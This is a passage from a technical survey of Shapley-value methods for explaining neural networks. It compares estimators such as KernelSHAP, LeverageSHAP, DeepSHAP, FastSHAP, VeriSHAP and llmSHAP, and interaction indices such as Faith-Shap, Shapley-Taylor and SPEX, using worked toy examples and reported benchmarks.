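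Practitioners had long known that pairing made KernelSHAP more accurate, but not why. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that paired KernelSHAP gives the same estimates as a regression with an extra term for every pair of features, without having to fit those terms. With 100 features, it fits 100 coefficients instead of 5,050. If no interaction involves more than two features, the estimates are exact once there are enough sampled coalitions to determine the fit. Their method, PolySHAP, also adds terms for larger groups and divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. It was more accurate than KernelSHAP in their tests, but it needs more sampled coalitions than it has terms.

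LeverageSHAP uses the same regression as KernelSHAP but samples coalitions with different probabilities. A coalition's *leverage* measures how strongly its value can influence the fit. Sampling by leverage makes every coalition size equally likely, whereas with 20 features, KernelSHAP's usual sampling chooses size 1 about five times as often as size 10.

LeverageSHAP also has a guarantee that, with enough coalitions, the squared error of its fit is very likely to be at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible. The number of coalitions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The guarantee covers the fit rather than each attribution, so it can allow inaccurate attributions when the best fit is poor. In network A the smallest squared error is 36, so a guarantee with $\varepsilon=1$ would allow the attributions 6, 0 and 2, whose squared error is 72. In network C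 the smallest squared error is zero, so the same guarantee allows only the exact answer.

### Better surrogates and better-chosen coalitions

Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo, or RegressionMSR, fits a more flexible approximation, often a set of decision trees, to the sampled coalitions. It computes the Shapley values of this surrogate, which is fast for trees. It then estimates the Shapley values of the surrogate's errors and adds them to the surrogate's values. The additivity axiom justifies this addition because the value function is the sum of the surrogate and its errors.

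The gain depends on the quality of the surrogate. Suppose a surrogate for network A credits the combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ with 5 points instead of 6. That leaves 1 point to estimate, and $x_1$ adds either 1 or 0 depending on the ordering. The standard error over $m$ random orderings would be $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, so 25 orderings would give the same precision as 900 without the surrogate. A bad surrogate leaves a large remainder and a noisy estimate. Without the correction for this remainder, the surrogate's mistakes would bias the attributions, and averaging over more orderings would not remove that error.

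All these methods fix how they sample before computing any outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the outputs computed so far to choose the next sample. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. At each step, the method evaluates the coalition and complement expected to reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values the most. It returns an estimate and a standard deviation for every feature, but the standard deviations are only as reliable as the Gaussian process's assumptions.

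In tests on 15 explanation tasks with 13 to 111 features, using 30 random seeds for each task, ShapleyOG on average had the lowest error of seven estimators at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It needed as few as half the evaluations of the next-best estimator, OddSHAP, which is also a regression on paired coalitions. On some tasks with 20 or fewer features, ShapleyOG came second or third.

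Choosing coalitions this way adds from under a minute for 1,024 evaluations to about 15 minutes for 8,192 on the larger tasks. OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner if an evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG is the better choice from a tenth of a second upwards. Evaluating a marginal value function can easily take that long, because each evaluation runs the network on every background row.

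### Passing credit backwards through the layers

DeepSHAP passes credit back through the layers by DeepLIFT's rules instead of sampling coalitions. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) describes how two of these rules relate to Shapley values.

The *Rescale* rule treats a hidden unit as two steps, a weighted sum and then a function such as ReLU. The second step has only one input, which gets credit for the whole change in output from the baseline, and this is exact. The rule then divides this credit among the features in proportion to how much each one changed the weighted sum. The paper calls this division "clearly an approximation", because it ignores cases where ReLU responds to one feature only when another is present.

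The *RevealCancel* rule separates the features that raise the weighted sum from those that lower it. It then computes the exact Shapley value of each group and divides that value proportionally among the group's features.

Both rules give the exact values for networks A, B and C. Two functions of two features, with the input (1,1) and the baseline (0,0), show where they go wrong:

| Function | Exact values | Rescale | RevealCancel |
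|---|---|---|---|
| $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2)$ | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$ | 6, −2 | 8, −4 | 6, −2 |

In the first function, neither feature changes the output without the other, so they should get equal credit. But both rules give $x_1$ twice as much because its weight is twice as large. In the second function, the features have opposite effects on the output, and RevealCancel handles this correctly.

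These errors are bias. Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal them, because DeepSHAP returns the same numbers every time when the background is fixed. Extra background rows correct a different problem, which is that the original version used the average input as its only baseline. The 2019 version computes attributions against each background row and averages them. This is the right procedure for marginal values, but the individual attributions are still approximate.

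Chen, Lundberg and Lee also compared DeepSHAP with two sampling methods on a neural network that fed its output into a tree-based model. They restored features in order of attribution and measured how quickly the predictions recovered. DeepSHAP did slightly better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples, and they suspected that noise in the sampled estimates caused the difference. The test favoured DeepSHAP, however, because the simulated target was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise, and dividing credit in proportion, as DeepSHAP does, is exact for a linear function.

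### Training a network to predict the attributions

FastSHAP moves most of the computation to a training phase. It trains a second network, the explainer, which takes the same input as the network being explained and outputs an attribution for every feature in a single pass. Training samples random inputs and random coalitions $S$, and penalises the squared difference between $v(S)$ and the sum of the predicted attributions for the features in $S$. This solves KernelSHAP's regression for all inputs together instead of one at a time.

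The explainer's outputs may not add up to the correct total, so FastSHAP adjusts them. If an explainer for network A predicted 1, 0 and 1, the total would be 6 points short, and spreading the shortfall evenly would give 3, 2 and 3. This corrects the total but leaves the attributions for $x_2$ and $x_3$ wrong. These errors come from imperfect training and from inputs unlike the training data. Sampling more coalitions when explaining an input cannot remove them, because the explainer does not use coalition samples at that stage.

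*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to neural operators, which are networks that predict physical quantities such as airflow from measurements on a grid of any size. Each grid point is a feature. The paper compares several methods, on a standard equation for fluid motion, with a reference that used 300,000 evaluations per explanation. At 64 grid points, KernelSHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.999 with the reference, and OperatorSHAP's had 0.995. At 1,024 points, KernelSHAP's correlation fell to 0.05 and OperatorSHAP's to 0.90. At the larger size, KernelSHAP had 16 times as many features to estimate but only twice as many evaluations (2,048 instead of 1,024).

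The reference was an estimate, so these correlations are approximate, but noise in the reference cannot explain a gap that wide. Training OperatorSHAP takes so many evaluations that it needs fewer overall than a rival method only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the rival. It therefore suits few users other than companies that attach an explanation to every prediction of a model that doesn't change.

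### Guaranteed bounds

VeriSHAP, the bounding algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, relies mainly on *bound propagation*, a technique from research on proving that neural networks behave safely. Given a range for each input, bound propagation calculates a range for the first layer's results, then for the second layer's, and so on to the output. The true output always lies inside the final range, which may be wider than necessary.

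VeriSHAP applies this to whole groups of coalitions. In network A, four coalitions exclude $x_1$. The marginal contribution of $x_1$ to each of them is between 0 and 6, so its Shapley value is too. If we split this group by whether $x_2$ is present, the contribution is always 0 in the half without $x_2$ and always 6 in the half with it. Each half has a total Shapley weight of 1/2, so the value is exactly 3.

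The algorithm never has to consider $x_3$ separately. Splitting on $x_3$ first would not have helped, which is why VeriSHAP uses the network's gradients to choose which feature to split on next. It always works on the groups that contribute most to the remaining gap. In the worst case, it ends with one coalition per group and does as much work as enumeration.

One test of VeriSHAP used a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each image was divided into 64 regions, which gives over $10^{19}$ coalitions. VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values for one image in 34 seconds, and the main pattern was visible after 25 seconds. This was possible because the network's output was constant across huge numbers of coalitions. The black baseline probably helped, since much of a digit image is already black.

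The table shows median times on tabular data for ten inputs per dataset, with 100 background rows and a limit of 600 seconds. "Within 10%" means that every attribution is known to plus or minus 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | VeriSHAP within 10% | VeriSHAP within 1% | VeriSHAP exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
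| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Exact values have thus been computed for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, and bounds for up to $2^{60}$. The bounds for Sonar are loose for practical purposes. If 60 features shared an output equally, each would get 1.7% of it, so an uncertainty of 10% would leave even the sign of most attributions unknown. In a separate run on one Sonar input, the uncertainty fell to 1.1% after 400 seconds, which is still large compared with the average share of 1.7%.

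VeriSHAP could not compute useful bounds for three other datasets: hepatitis C with 28 features, lung cancer with 56 and online news with 58. The lung cancer network had only two hidden layers of four units each, while the Sonar network had two layers of 32. The width of the first bounds predicts success much better than the number of features or the size of the network, neither of which is reliable, so a user can find out early whether to continue.

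Boetius and colleagues used exact values to measure the errors of the usual estimators on networks too large for enumeration. Earlier comparisons had mostly relied on tiny networks or on tree-based models, for which fast exact methods exist. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP. Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo closely matched LeverageSHAP with a linear surrogate, but with a tree surrogate it did well on some datasets and badly on others. Tests on tree-based models had not revealed this weakness. More generally, the most accurate estimator on tree-based models may not be the most accurate on a neural network.

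A single run of an estimator is much faster than VeriSHAP but doesn't show how large its error is. To measure the spread of the estimates, Boetius and colleagues ran each estimator 100 times. At the largest sample size that fitted in memory, 100 runs of KernelSHAP on the mushroom network took 346 seconds, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25 seconds. For a small network that needs precise attributions, it makes sense to try VeriSHAP first. All the networks in these tests were small, far below the size of a language model.

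### Models whose outputs are random

In the methods described so far, evaluating the same coalition twice gives the same result. But a language model usually samples each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this randomness affects Shapley values.

The efficiency axiom is the first to fail when a model's answers vary between runs. In the Shapley formula, most coalitions appear with a plus sign for one feature and a minus sign for another, and these terms cancel when the attributions are summed. If the model is run again for each term, the two terms can differ and not cancel, so the attributions need not add up to the output.

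One remedy is to store the answer for each coalition and reuse it. This restores the correct total and, for ten features, reduces the number of calls to the model from 10,240 to 1,024. But it also hides the randomness, because the resulting values exactly explain only one set of answers, which the model may never produce again.

Suppose that network A's outputs had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The attribution for $x_1$ would then have a standard deviation of 0.75, even when computed from the stored values of all eight coalitions. A second set of outputs would give noticeably different attributions, but each set of attributions would still sum exactly to the difference between its own outputs for the full and empty coalitions.

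The other remedy is to average several answers per coalition. With 56 answers for each of the eight coalitions, the standard error falls to 0.1. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging steadies the attributions but does not by itself guarantee the right total, because two averages of fresh answers still differ slightly. Storing and reusing the averages gives both steadier attributions and the right total, but it takes 448 calls for just three features.

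In their small experiment, they gave GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, lists of a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease. Each symptom was a feature, and the value of a coalition was the similarity between the model's answer to the shortened list and its answer to the full one. Attributions computed from stored answers stayed close to those computed from fresh answers for every number of symptoms tested. Removing one symptom at a time was much faster, but its agreement with the Shapley values fluctuated. The standard for comparison was itself random, and the test used a single model at a setting that allows little randomness, so the results don't show how large the problem is elsewhere.

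### Checking an estimate

The basic check is to repeat the calculation with a different random seed. With permutation sampling, a single run is enough to estimate the error, because each ordering is a repetition. Suppose $x_1$ adds 6 in 56 of 100 random orderings for network A and 0 in the rest. Its estimated value is 3.36, and the standard error, calculated from the spread of the 100 credits, is 0.30. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 2.8 to 3.9, and includes the exact value of 3.

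For KernelSHAP and other regression methods, one can split the budget into 20 independent runs, average their estimates, and divide the standard deviation across runs by $\sqrt{20}$ to get the standard error of the average. When orderings are paired with their reverses, each pair counts as one repetition because its two orderings are not independent.

Rankings need a separate check. In the same 100 orderings, $x_2$ has an estimated value of 2.64, so a chart would place $x_1$ above it, although their exact values are equal. The right test uses the interval for the difference rather than the two separate intervals, because the errors are not independent. In each ordering, whatever $x_1$ gains $x_2$ loses, so the difference of 0.72 has a standard error of 0.60, larger than it would be with independent errors. The interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 1.9, which includes zero, so the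 two features should be reported as tied. With many features, it is easier to repeat the whole explanation 20 times and count how often the same features rank highest.

Repetition reveals only the errors that change from run to run. If every run uses the same 100 background rows, the intervals leave out the error due to the choice of background, so the user should draw new rows as well. Repeating DeepSHAP or a trained explainer gives the same numbers each time, with the same bias. For these methods, one can compare the attributions for a few inputs with those from a long sampling run. One can also combine the features into 16 groups, enumerate all 65,536 coalitions, and see how close a sampling method comes to the exact values for those groups.

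Many users check whether the attributions add up to the output. Most of these methods guarantee that total, so the check reveals almost nothing about the accuracy of the individual attributions. KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP impose the total as a constraint, FastSHAP adjusts its results to match it, and DeepSHAP's rules preserve it at every layer. In permutation sampling, the changes along any ordering add up to the full difference, so even one ordering of network A, with credits of 6, 0 and 2, passes the check. KernelSHAP's attributions at 1,024 grid points had the right total even though their correlation was 0.05. A wrong total can expose a programming mistake, such as explaining the wrong output. If a method does not force the total, a gap reveals an error, but several errors can also cancel and leave no gap.

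Testing the attributions on coalitions that played no part in the estimate is more informative. The test adds up the attributions of the features present in each coalition and compares the sum with the network's output. Stiller and colleagues did this with 10,000 random coalitions per explanation and summarised the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and negative for one worse than predicting the average. KernelSHAP's median $R^2$ at 1,024 points was −2.5, which is a clear warning and requires no reference values to compute. A middling score is harder to interpret. On a shallow-water task with 64 points, OperatorSHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.996 with the reference but an $R^2$ of only 0.57. Even exact Shapley values can fit badly if the network's output is far from a sum of separate effects, as with network A, where the exact values miss the output for four of the six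 partial coalitions by 3.

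## What one number per feature leaves out about interactions

Network A's exact Shapley values miss four coalitions by 3 because of an interaction, a part of the output that depends on several features together and is not a sum of their separate effects. Shapley values include every interaction in full, but they split each one equally among the features involved and add the shares to the features' separate effects, so a reader sees only the merged number. Papers that propose richer explanations often say that Shapley values ignore interactions, which is misleading. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), for instance, says that such methods "do not consider interactions".

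### Equal shares of every interaction

The interaction terms are the weights on the unanimity games in the uniqueness proof. A formula called the Möbius transform gives the term for any group of features $T$:

$$m_T=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S)$$

A single feature's term is the change in output when that feature alone joins the baseline. A pair's term is $v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\varnothing)$, the change from adding both features minus the changes from adding each alone. A triple's term is the part of its total change that the terms of its single features and pairs don't account for. The terms of all the groups inside a coalition, plus $v(\varnothing)$, sum exactly to the coalition's value, so the terms contain the same information as the full list of coalition values.

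| Interaction term | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| every other group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In network A, $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute nothing alone and 6 together. In network B, each contributes 6 alone, but the two still contribute only 6 together, so the pair's interaction term of −6 cancels the double counting. In network C, the features do not interact.

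To see how a Shapley value treats these terms, follow one of them through a random ordering. The term $m_T$ enters the output when the last member of $T$ arrives, and that member gets all the credit for it. Each of the $|T|$ members is equally likely to be last, so the average share is $m_T/|T|$, and

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m_T}{|T|}.$$

For $x_1$ this gives 0 + 6/2 = 3 in network A, 6 − 6/2 = 3 in network B and 3 in network C.

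### Removing a feature

Setting a feature to its baseline value eliminates every term that contains it, not just the feature's share:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})=\sum_{T\ni i}m_T$$

| Change in output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding $x_1$ to the baseline | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Removing $x_1$ from the full input | −6 | 0 | −3 |
| Removing both $x_1$ and $x_2$ | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The Shapley value of $x_1$ is 3 in each network, but removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 only in network C. Removing both features lowers the output by 6 in all three networks. This equals the sum of their Shapley values because neither feature interacts with anything outside the pair.

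When no interaction involves more than two features, a feature's Shapley value is exactly halfway between its effect when it joins the baseline and its effect when it leaves the full input. Computing these two effects along with the Shapley values provides a test for interactions, because a feature whose two effects differ takes part in an interaction. The test takes little compute, requiring 42 coalitions for 20 features.

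Even when adding a feature to the baseline has the same effect as adding it last to complete the full input, its Shapley value can differ from that effect. Suppose a function outputs 1 when at least two of three features are present, and 0 otherwise. Adding one feature to the baseline changes nothing, and neither does removing one from the full input. But each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, which reflects a case the two effects miss, where adding the feature changes the output because exactly one other is present. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel, leaving the two effects and the Shapley value equal even though the feature interacts with others.

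### Measuring the loss

KernelSHAP's regression finds the additive function closest to $v$, where additive means that each feature always adds the same amount. This is a projection, so different choices of $v$ can produce the same result. With 20 features, it reduces the 1,048,575 values of $v$ on nonempty feature subsets to 20 numbers.

The residual is $v$ minus the additive function. In network A, it is −3 for the four coalitions that contain exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$. In network B, it is +3 for the same four coalitions, and in network C it is zero for every coalition.

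Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, were the first to measure this loss for each feature. They treat the coalitions as corners of a cube, with an edge wherever adding one feature turns one coalition into another. To analyse feature $i$, they label each edge that adds $i$ with the marginal contribution of $i$ there, and all other edges with zero. If $i$ has no interactions, some value function has exactly these differences between neighbouring corners. Otherwise, they find the value function whose differences best fit the labels by least squares. The Shapley value of $i$ is that function's value at the full coalition minus its value at the empty one, and the residual of $i$ is the set of mismatches left on the edges.

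In network A, the marginal contribution of $x_1$ is 0 without $x_2$ and 6 with it. The closest value function rises by 1.5 and 4.5 on those edges, an error of 1.5 on each. The error is also 1.5 on every edge where $x_2$ joins. The norm of these errors (the square root of their summed squares) is half that of the contributions. Network B gives the same errors with opposite signs, and therefore the same norm, so the norm can reveal an interaction but not whether the two features reinforce or duplicate each other.

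The residual of a set of features is the sum of its members' residuals. This sum is zero for the set of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which confirms that they interact only with each other.

One of the paper's examples is an invented admissions rule, $f(g,d)=g+d-2gd$, which admits an applicant if the result is positive. Gender $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and $d$ is 1 or −1 for the two departments. A woman applying to department 1 gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is rejected, while a man applying there gets −1 + 1 + 2 = 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero in the background data, the woman's Shapley values for gender and department are both zero, because each feature's half of the −2 interaction cancels its separate effect of 1. An auditor who saw only these values would be reassured, but would notice the problem from the residuals, which are not zero.

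The same cancellation occurred in a model trained on real data. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied. At hour 10 with a light reading of 320, the coalition values were:

| Present features | Average predicted probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.24 |
| hour | 0.25 |
| light | 0.40 |
| hour and light | 0.01 |

Light raises the prediction by 0.16 when the hour is absent and lowers it by 0.24 when the hour is present. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04. On a chart, light would seem to barely matter, although the large residual shows that it does. The model was a tree with two inputs, so the experiment shows that this cancellation can happen in practice but not how often it happens in neural networks.

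A residual can be nonzero even when the model has no interactions. For example, the model $x_1+3x_2$ has none. Suppose its two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\alpha$. For the input (1,1), the conditional Shapley values are $1+\alpha$ and $3-\alpha$, and each residual has norm $2\alpha$. The value function contains a pair term of $-4\alpha$ because each feature's value helps predict the other's. Under the marginal value function, the pair term and both residuals are zero. An analyst who finds an interaction in a conditional explanation should therefore check whether it also appears in the marginal one before attributing it to the model.

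Computing these residuals exactly requires evaluating every coalition of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also had no evidence that the residuals help people make better decisions. A residual indicates that a feature interacts with others, and residuals of larger sets can help identify which ones, but an interaction term directly identifies the interacting features and gives the sign of their interaction.

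### Three ways to report interactions

Reporting every interaction term would lose no information, but 20 features have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million terms in all. Explanations therefore usually stop at pairs and need a rule for handling terms involving three or more features. Several such rules exist, called interaction indices, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) sets out the conditions behind them. The three main Shapley-based indices all satisfy versions of additivity, symmetry and the null-player condition. Adding efficiency to these conditions determines a unique attribution for single features but not for interactions, so each index needs a further requirement.

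The oldest of the three is the *Shapley interaction index*, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published in 1999. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives it for a pair as

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket measures how much the presence of $j$ changes the marginal contribution of $i$, and the index averages this change over coalitions of the other features. A positive value means that the two features reinforce each other, and a negative value means that they are redundant. The index for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 6 in network A, −6 in network B and 0 in network C. The index does not divide up the output, because the Shapley values of single features already add up to the full difference from the baseline. Reporting pair values beside these single-feature values therefore counts the interactions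 twice.

The *Shapley-Taylor index* removes this double counting. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, first set a limit on the size of the groups they report. The index gives each group below the limit only its own Möbius term, and divides the terms of groups above the limit among the groups at the limit. With a limit of two, a feature's number is its effect when it alone is added to the baseline, and a three-way term is split equally among its three pairs. All the numbers add up to the output difference.

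*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the regression used in KernelSHAP to include interactions. It keeps KernelSHAP's weights and its constraint on the coefficients' total, but adds a coefficient for every pair of features, or for every group up to a chosen size. The best-fitting coefficients are the interaction index. If the maximum group size is one, they are the ordinary Shapley values.

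The two newer indices reproduce the Möbius terms of networks A, B and C exactly, because no interaction there involves more than two features. The differences appear with a larger interaction, such as $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which needs all three features and has a single three-way term of 6. The table shows the numbers each method assigns and the outputs they predict when added up. The squared error covers the six coalitions of one or two features.

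| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Prediction for 1, 2 and 3 features present | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | | | 0, 0, 6 | |
| Shapley values alone | 2 | | 2, 4, 6 | 60 |
| Shapley values with Shapley interaction index | 2 | 3 | 2, 7, 15 | 159 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 0, 2, 6 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | −1, 1, 6 | 6 |

Faith-Shap fits best by construction, but it gives −1 to features that never lower the output. These values are fitted coefficients, so reading them as effects would be a mistake. Shapley-Taylor's zeros do have a direct meaning, which is that no feature changes the output alone.

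The indices can even give the same interaction different signs. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 units through friction.

| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

Working together appears neutral in the first row, helpful in the second and harmful in the third. Tsai and colleagues prefer the third, which is close to the contribution of 1 and the loss of 0.1 that define the task. Shapley-Taylor credits each person only with what they achieve alone, which is nothing, so the pairs' values must add up to the team's whole output of 5.5. But those values also reflect a real benefit, since two people produce 1.9 units together and nothing apart. A single number per pair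 cannot show that cooperation helps in a team of two but does slight harm in a larger one.

Pair terms do not always help. For the function that outputs 1 when at least two of three features are present, the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this a flaw in the index, because the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3, which seems more natural for a majority vote. But Faith-Shap's best fit also gives every pair zero, and it gives each feature 1/3. Pair terms cannot improve that fit, and only the three-way term of −2 removes the remaining error.

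Faith-Shap is the best of the three for predicting how the network responds to partial inputs. Shapley-Taylor suits a reader who wants each feature's effect measured from a meaningful baseline. An explanation needs to name the index and the largest group size it uses, because both can change the numbers.

### Estimating interactions

Faith-Shap takes fewer evaluations to estimate, because a regression can use every sampled coalition to estimate all its coefficients at once. On film reviews of 15 words, the regression needed 887 evaluations to bring the average squared error below 0.001. Permutation sampling needed 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index.

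The number of coefficients still grows quickly, and so does the number of coalitions to sample. For 100 features, adding all triples to the pairs raises the number of coefficients from 5,050 to 166,750. PolySHAP, the regression method of Fumagalli and colleagues, lets the user choose which terms to fit. An analyst with 20 features who suspects that only income and debt interact can fit 21 coefficients instead of 210. However, omitted interactions can distort the coefficients of the included ones.

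Other methods search for the important interactions without listing every possible one. SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, handles around 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It chooses which features to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. It then uses the changes in the model's output to identify the features in each large interaction. For 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

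*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by fitting decision trees to the outputs on randomly masked inputs, then extracting the interactions from the trees. It relied on the observation that, in language models, a large interaction among several words usually comes with large interactions among subsets of those words. In tests on sentiment analysis and image captioning, over 80% of the immediate subsets of important interactions were also important.

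Part of this pattern arises because SPEX and ProxySPEX measure Fourier coefficients, which depend on whether an even or odd number of a group's features is absent. Network A's single pair term of 6 becomes four Fourier coefficients of size 1.5: one for the pair, one for each of its two members and one for the empty set. Any function that requires several features at once has this hierarchy when written in Fourier form. The hierarchy still makes the search easier, but it doesn't show that a model combines words step by step.

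*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits trees and calculates their interactions directly from the leaves. This calculation stays fast for deep trees, whereas the computation ProxySPEX needs to extract interactions can quadruple with each additional level of a tree, forcing it to discard detail. ProxySHAP can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them as a correction, as regression-adjusted Monte Carlo does for single features.

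The benchmark covered 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-text pairs. The most accurate methods had previously been ProxySPEX for small numbers of evaluations and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, for large ones. ProxySHAP had lower errors than both, often by orders of magnitude.

The correction needs many more samples for larger interactions. For $m$ sampled coalitions of $n$ features, Thies and colleagues proved that the worst-case variance of the correction's estimator grows in proportion to $(\log n)/m$ for single features and $n^{k-1}/m$ for groups of size $k\ge 2$. With 30 features, keeping the worst-case variance as low for triples as for pairs therefore takes roughly 30 times as many samples, and groups of four take roughly 30 times as many as triples. Beyond some point, the correction adds more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. Thies and colleagues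 recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. In their experiments on medium-sized problems, that meant more than 10,000 evaluations.

Without the correction, the trees' errors carry over into ProxySHAP's results. Many of the tabular models in the benchmark were made of trees, which favours a method that fits trees. Thies and colleagues also tested neural networks and found the same advantage for ProxySHAP, although they could compute exact answers by enumeration only for up to 25 features. For larger image-text models, they had to judge explanations by how well the explanations predicted the effects of masking. The ranking of the methods is convincing, but a user cannot tell from it how accurate ProxySHAP's interactions are for a particular large network.

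### Interactions in language and vision-language models

Interactions are clear in language, where some words change the meaning of others. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word one number assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". Masking "never" leaves "fails to impress" and turns the classifier's score negative. An interaction term can show that the positive sentiment comes from the two words together. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same effect in a network that scores film reviews. For a review saying that fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", the negation accounted for 78% of the total change in the score.

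Butler and colleagues measured how much interaction terms improve predictions of a model's output on randomly masked inputs. Across four datasets, some with inputs of up to 512 words, explanations with interactions had an $R^2$ about 15% to 25% higher than additive ones. On two of the datasets, around 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full fit. The additive explanations came from LASSO, a strong baseline that uses regression to keep only the most useful features. SHAP had done much worse in earlier tests, with an $R^2$ below zero, partly because random masks hide about half the words, while SHAP's regression gives most weight to coalitions with nearly all or nearly none of them.

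The interactions SPEX found also overlapped with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering questions about several documents. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations are a flat list, while SPEX outputs combinations, so the overlap cannot show whether people think in those combinations or understand them.

In vision-language models, the output depends on how well two inputs match. CLIP, for example, converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures their similarity. If the caption mentions a dog, a high score should depend on the word "dog" together with the image patches that show one. Separate attributions for words and patches cannot show which words go with which patches.

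*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, which reports such pairs. It fits single and pairwise terms to the similarity scores of masked images and captions. Its weights come from the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value in which each feature is present independently with the same probability $p$. Setting $p$ above one half makes the explanation rely more on lightly masked inputs, which resemble real ones. Because CLIP processes images and text separately, encoding 100 masked images and 100 masked captions gives 10,000 scores. On two standard image datasets, explanations with pairs outperformed those without them. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same approach to a medical image-text model.

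An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 word fragments form 25,425 pairs. For inputs of this size, FIxLIP by default keeps the 72 patches and fragments with the largest individual attributions and computes only the 2,556 pairs among them. Dhamdhere and colleagues also selected influential words before looking for interactions. Filtering this way can discard the most important interactions. In the admissions example, gender and department both have attributions of zero, so a filter based on Shapley values would drop both and miss their interaction. For image-text models, Baniecki and colleagues offer a safer alternative that keeps all the features but computes only the 5,880 pairs of one patch and one text fragment.

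The newest evidence on how stable these interactions are comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), who studied 50 open language models on multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They used Möbius terms, together with terms for groups of words in which any one word is enough to produce the effect. The strongest 3% to 5% of the terms reproduced a model's scores on all masked versions of a question with little error, which is evidence that few interactions matter. They also prove that the complete set of terms matches the scores exactly, but this is true of any function, so it doesn't show that few interactions matter.

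They then made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the term for "lay" and "eggs" only fell from 0.62 to 0.61, but the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When a prompt change altered a model's answer, about half of the strong interactions switched sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them switched sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

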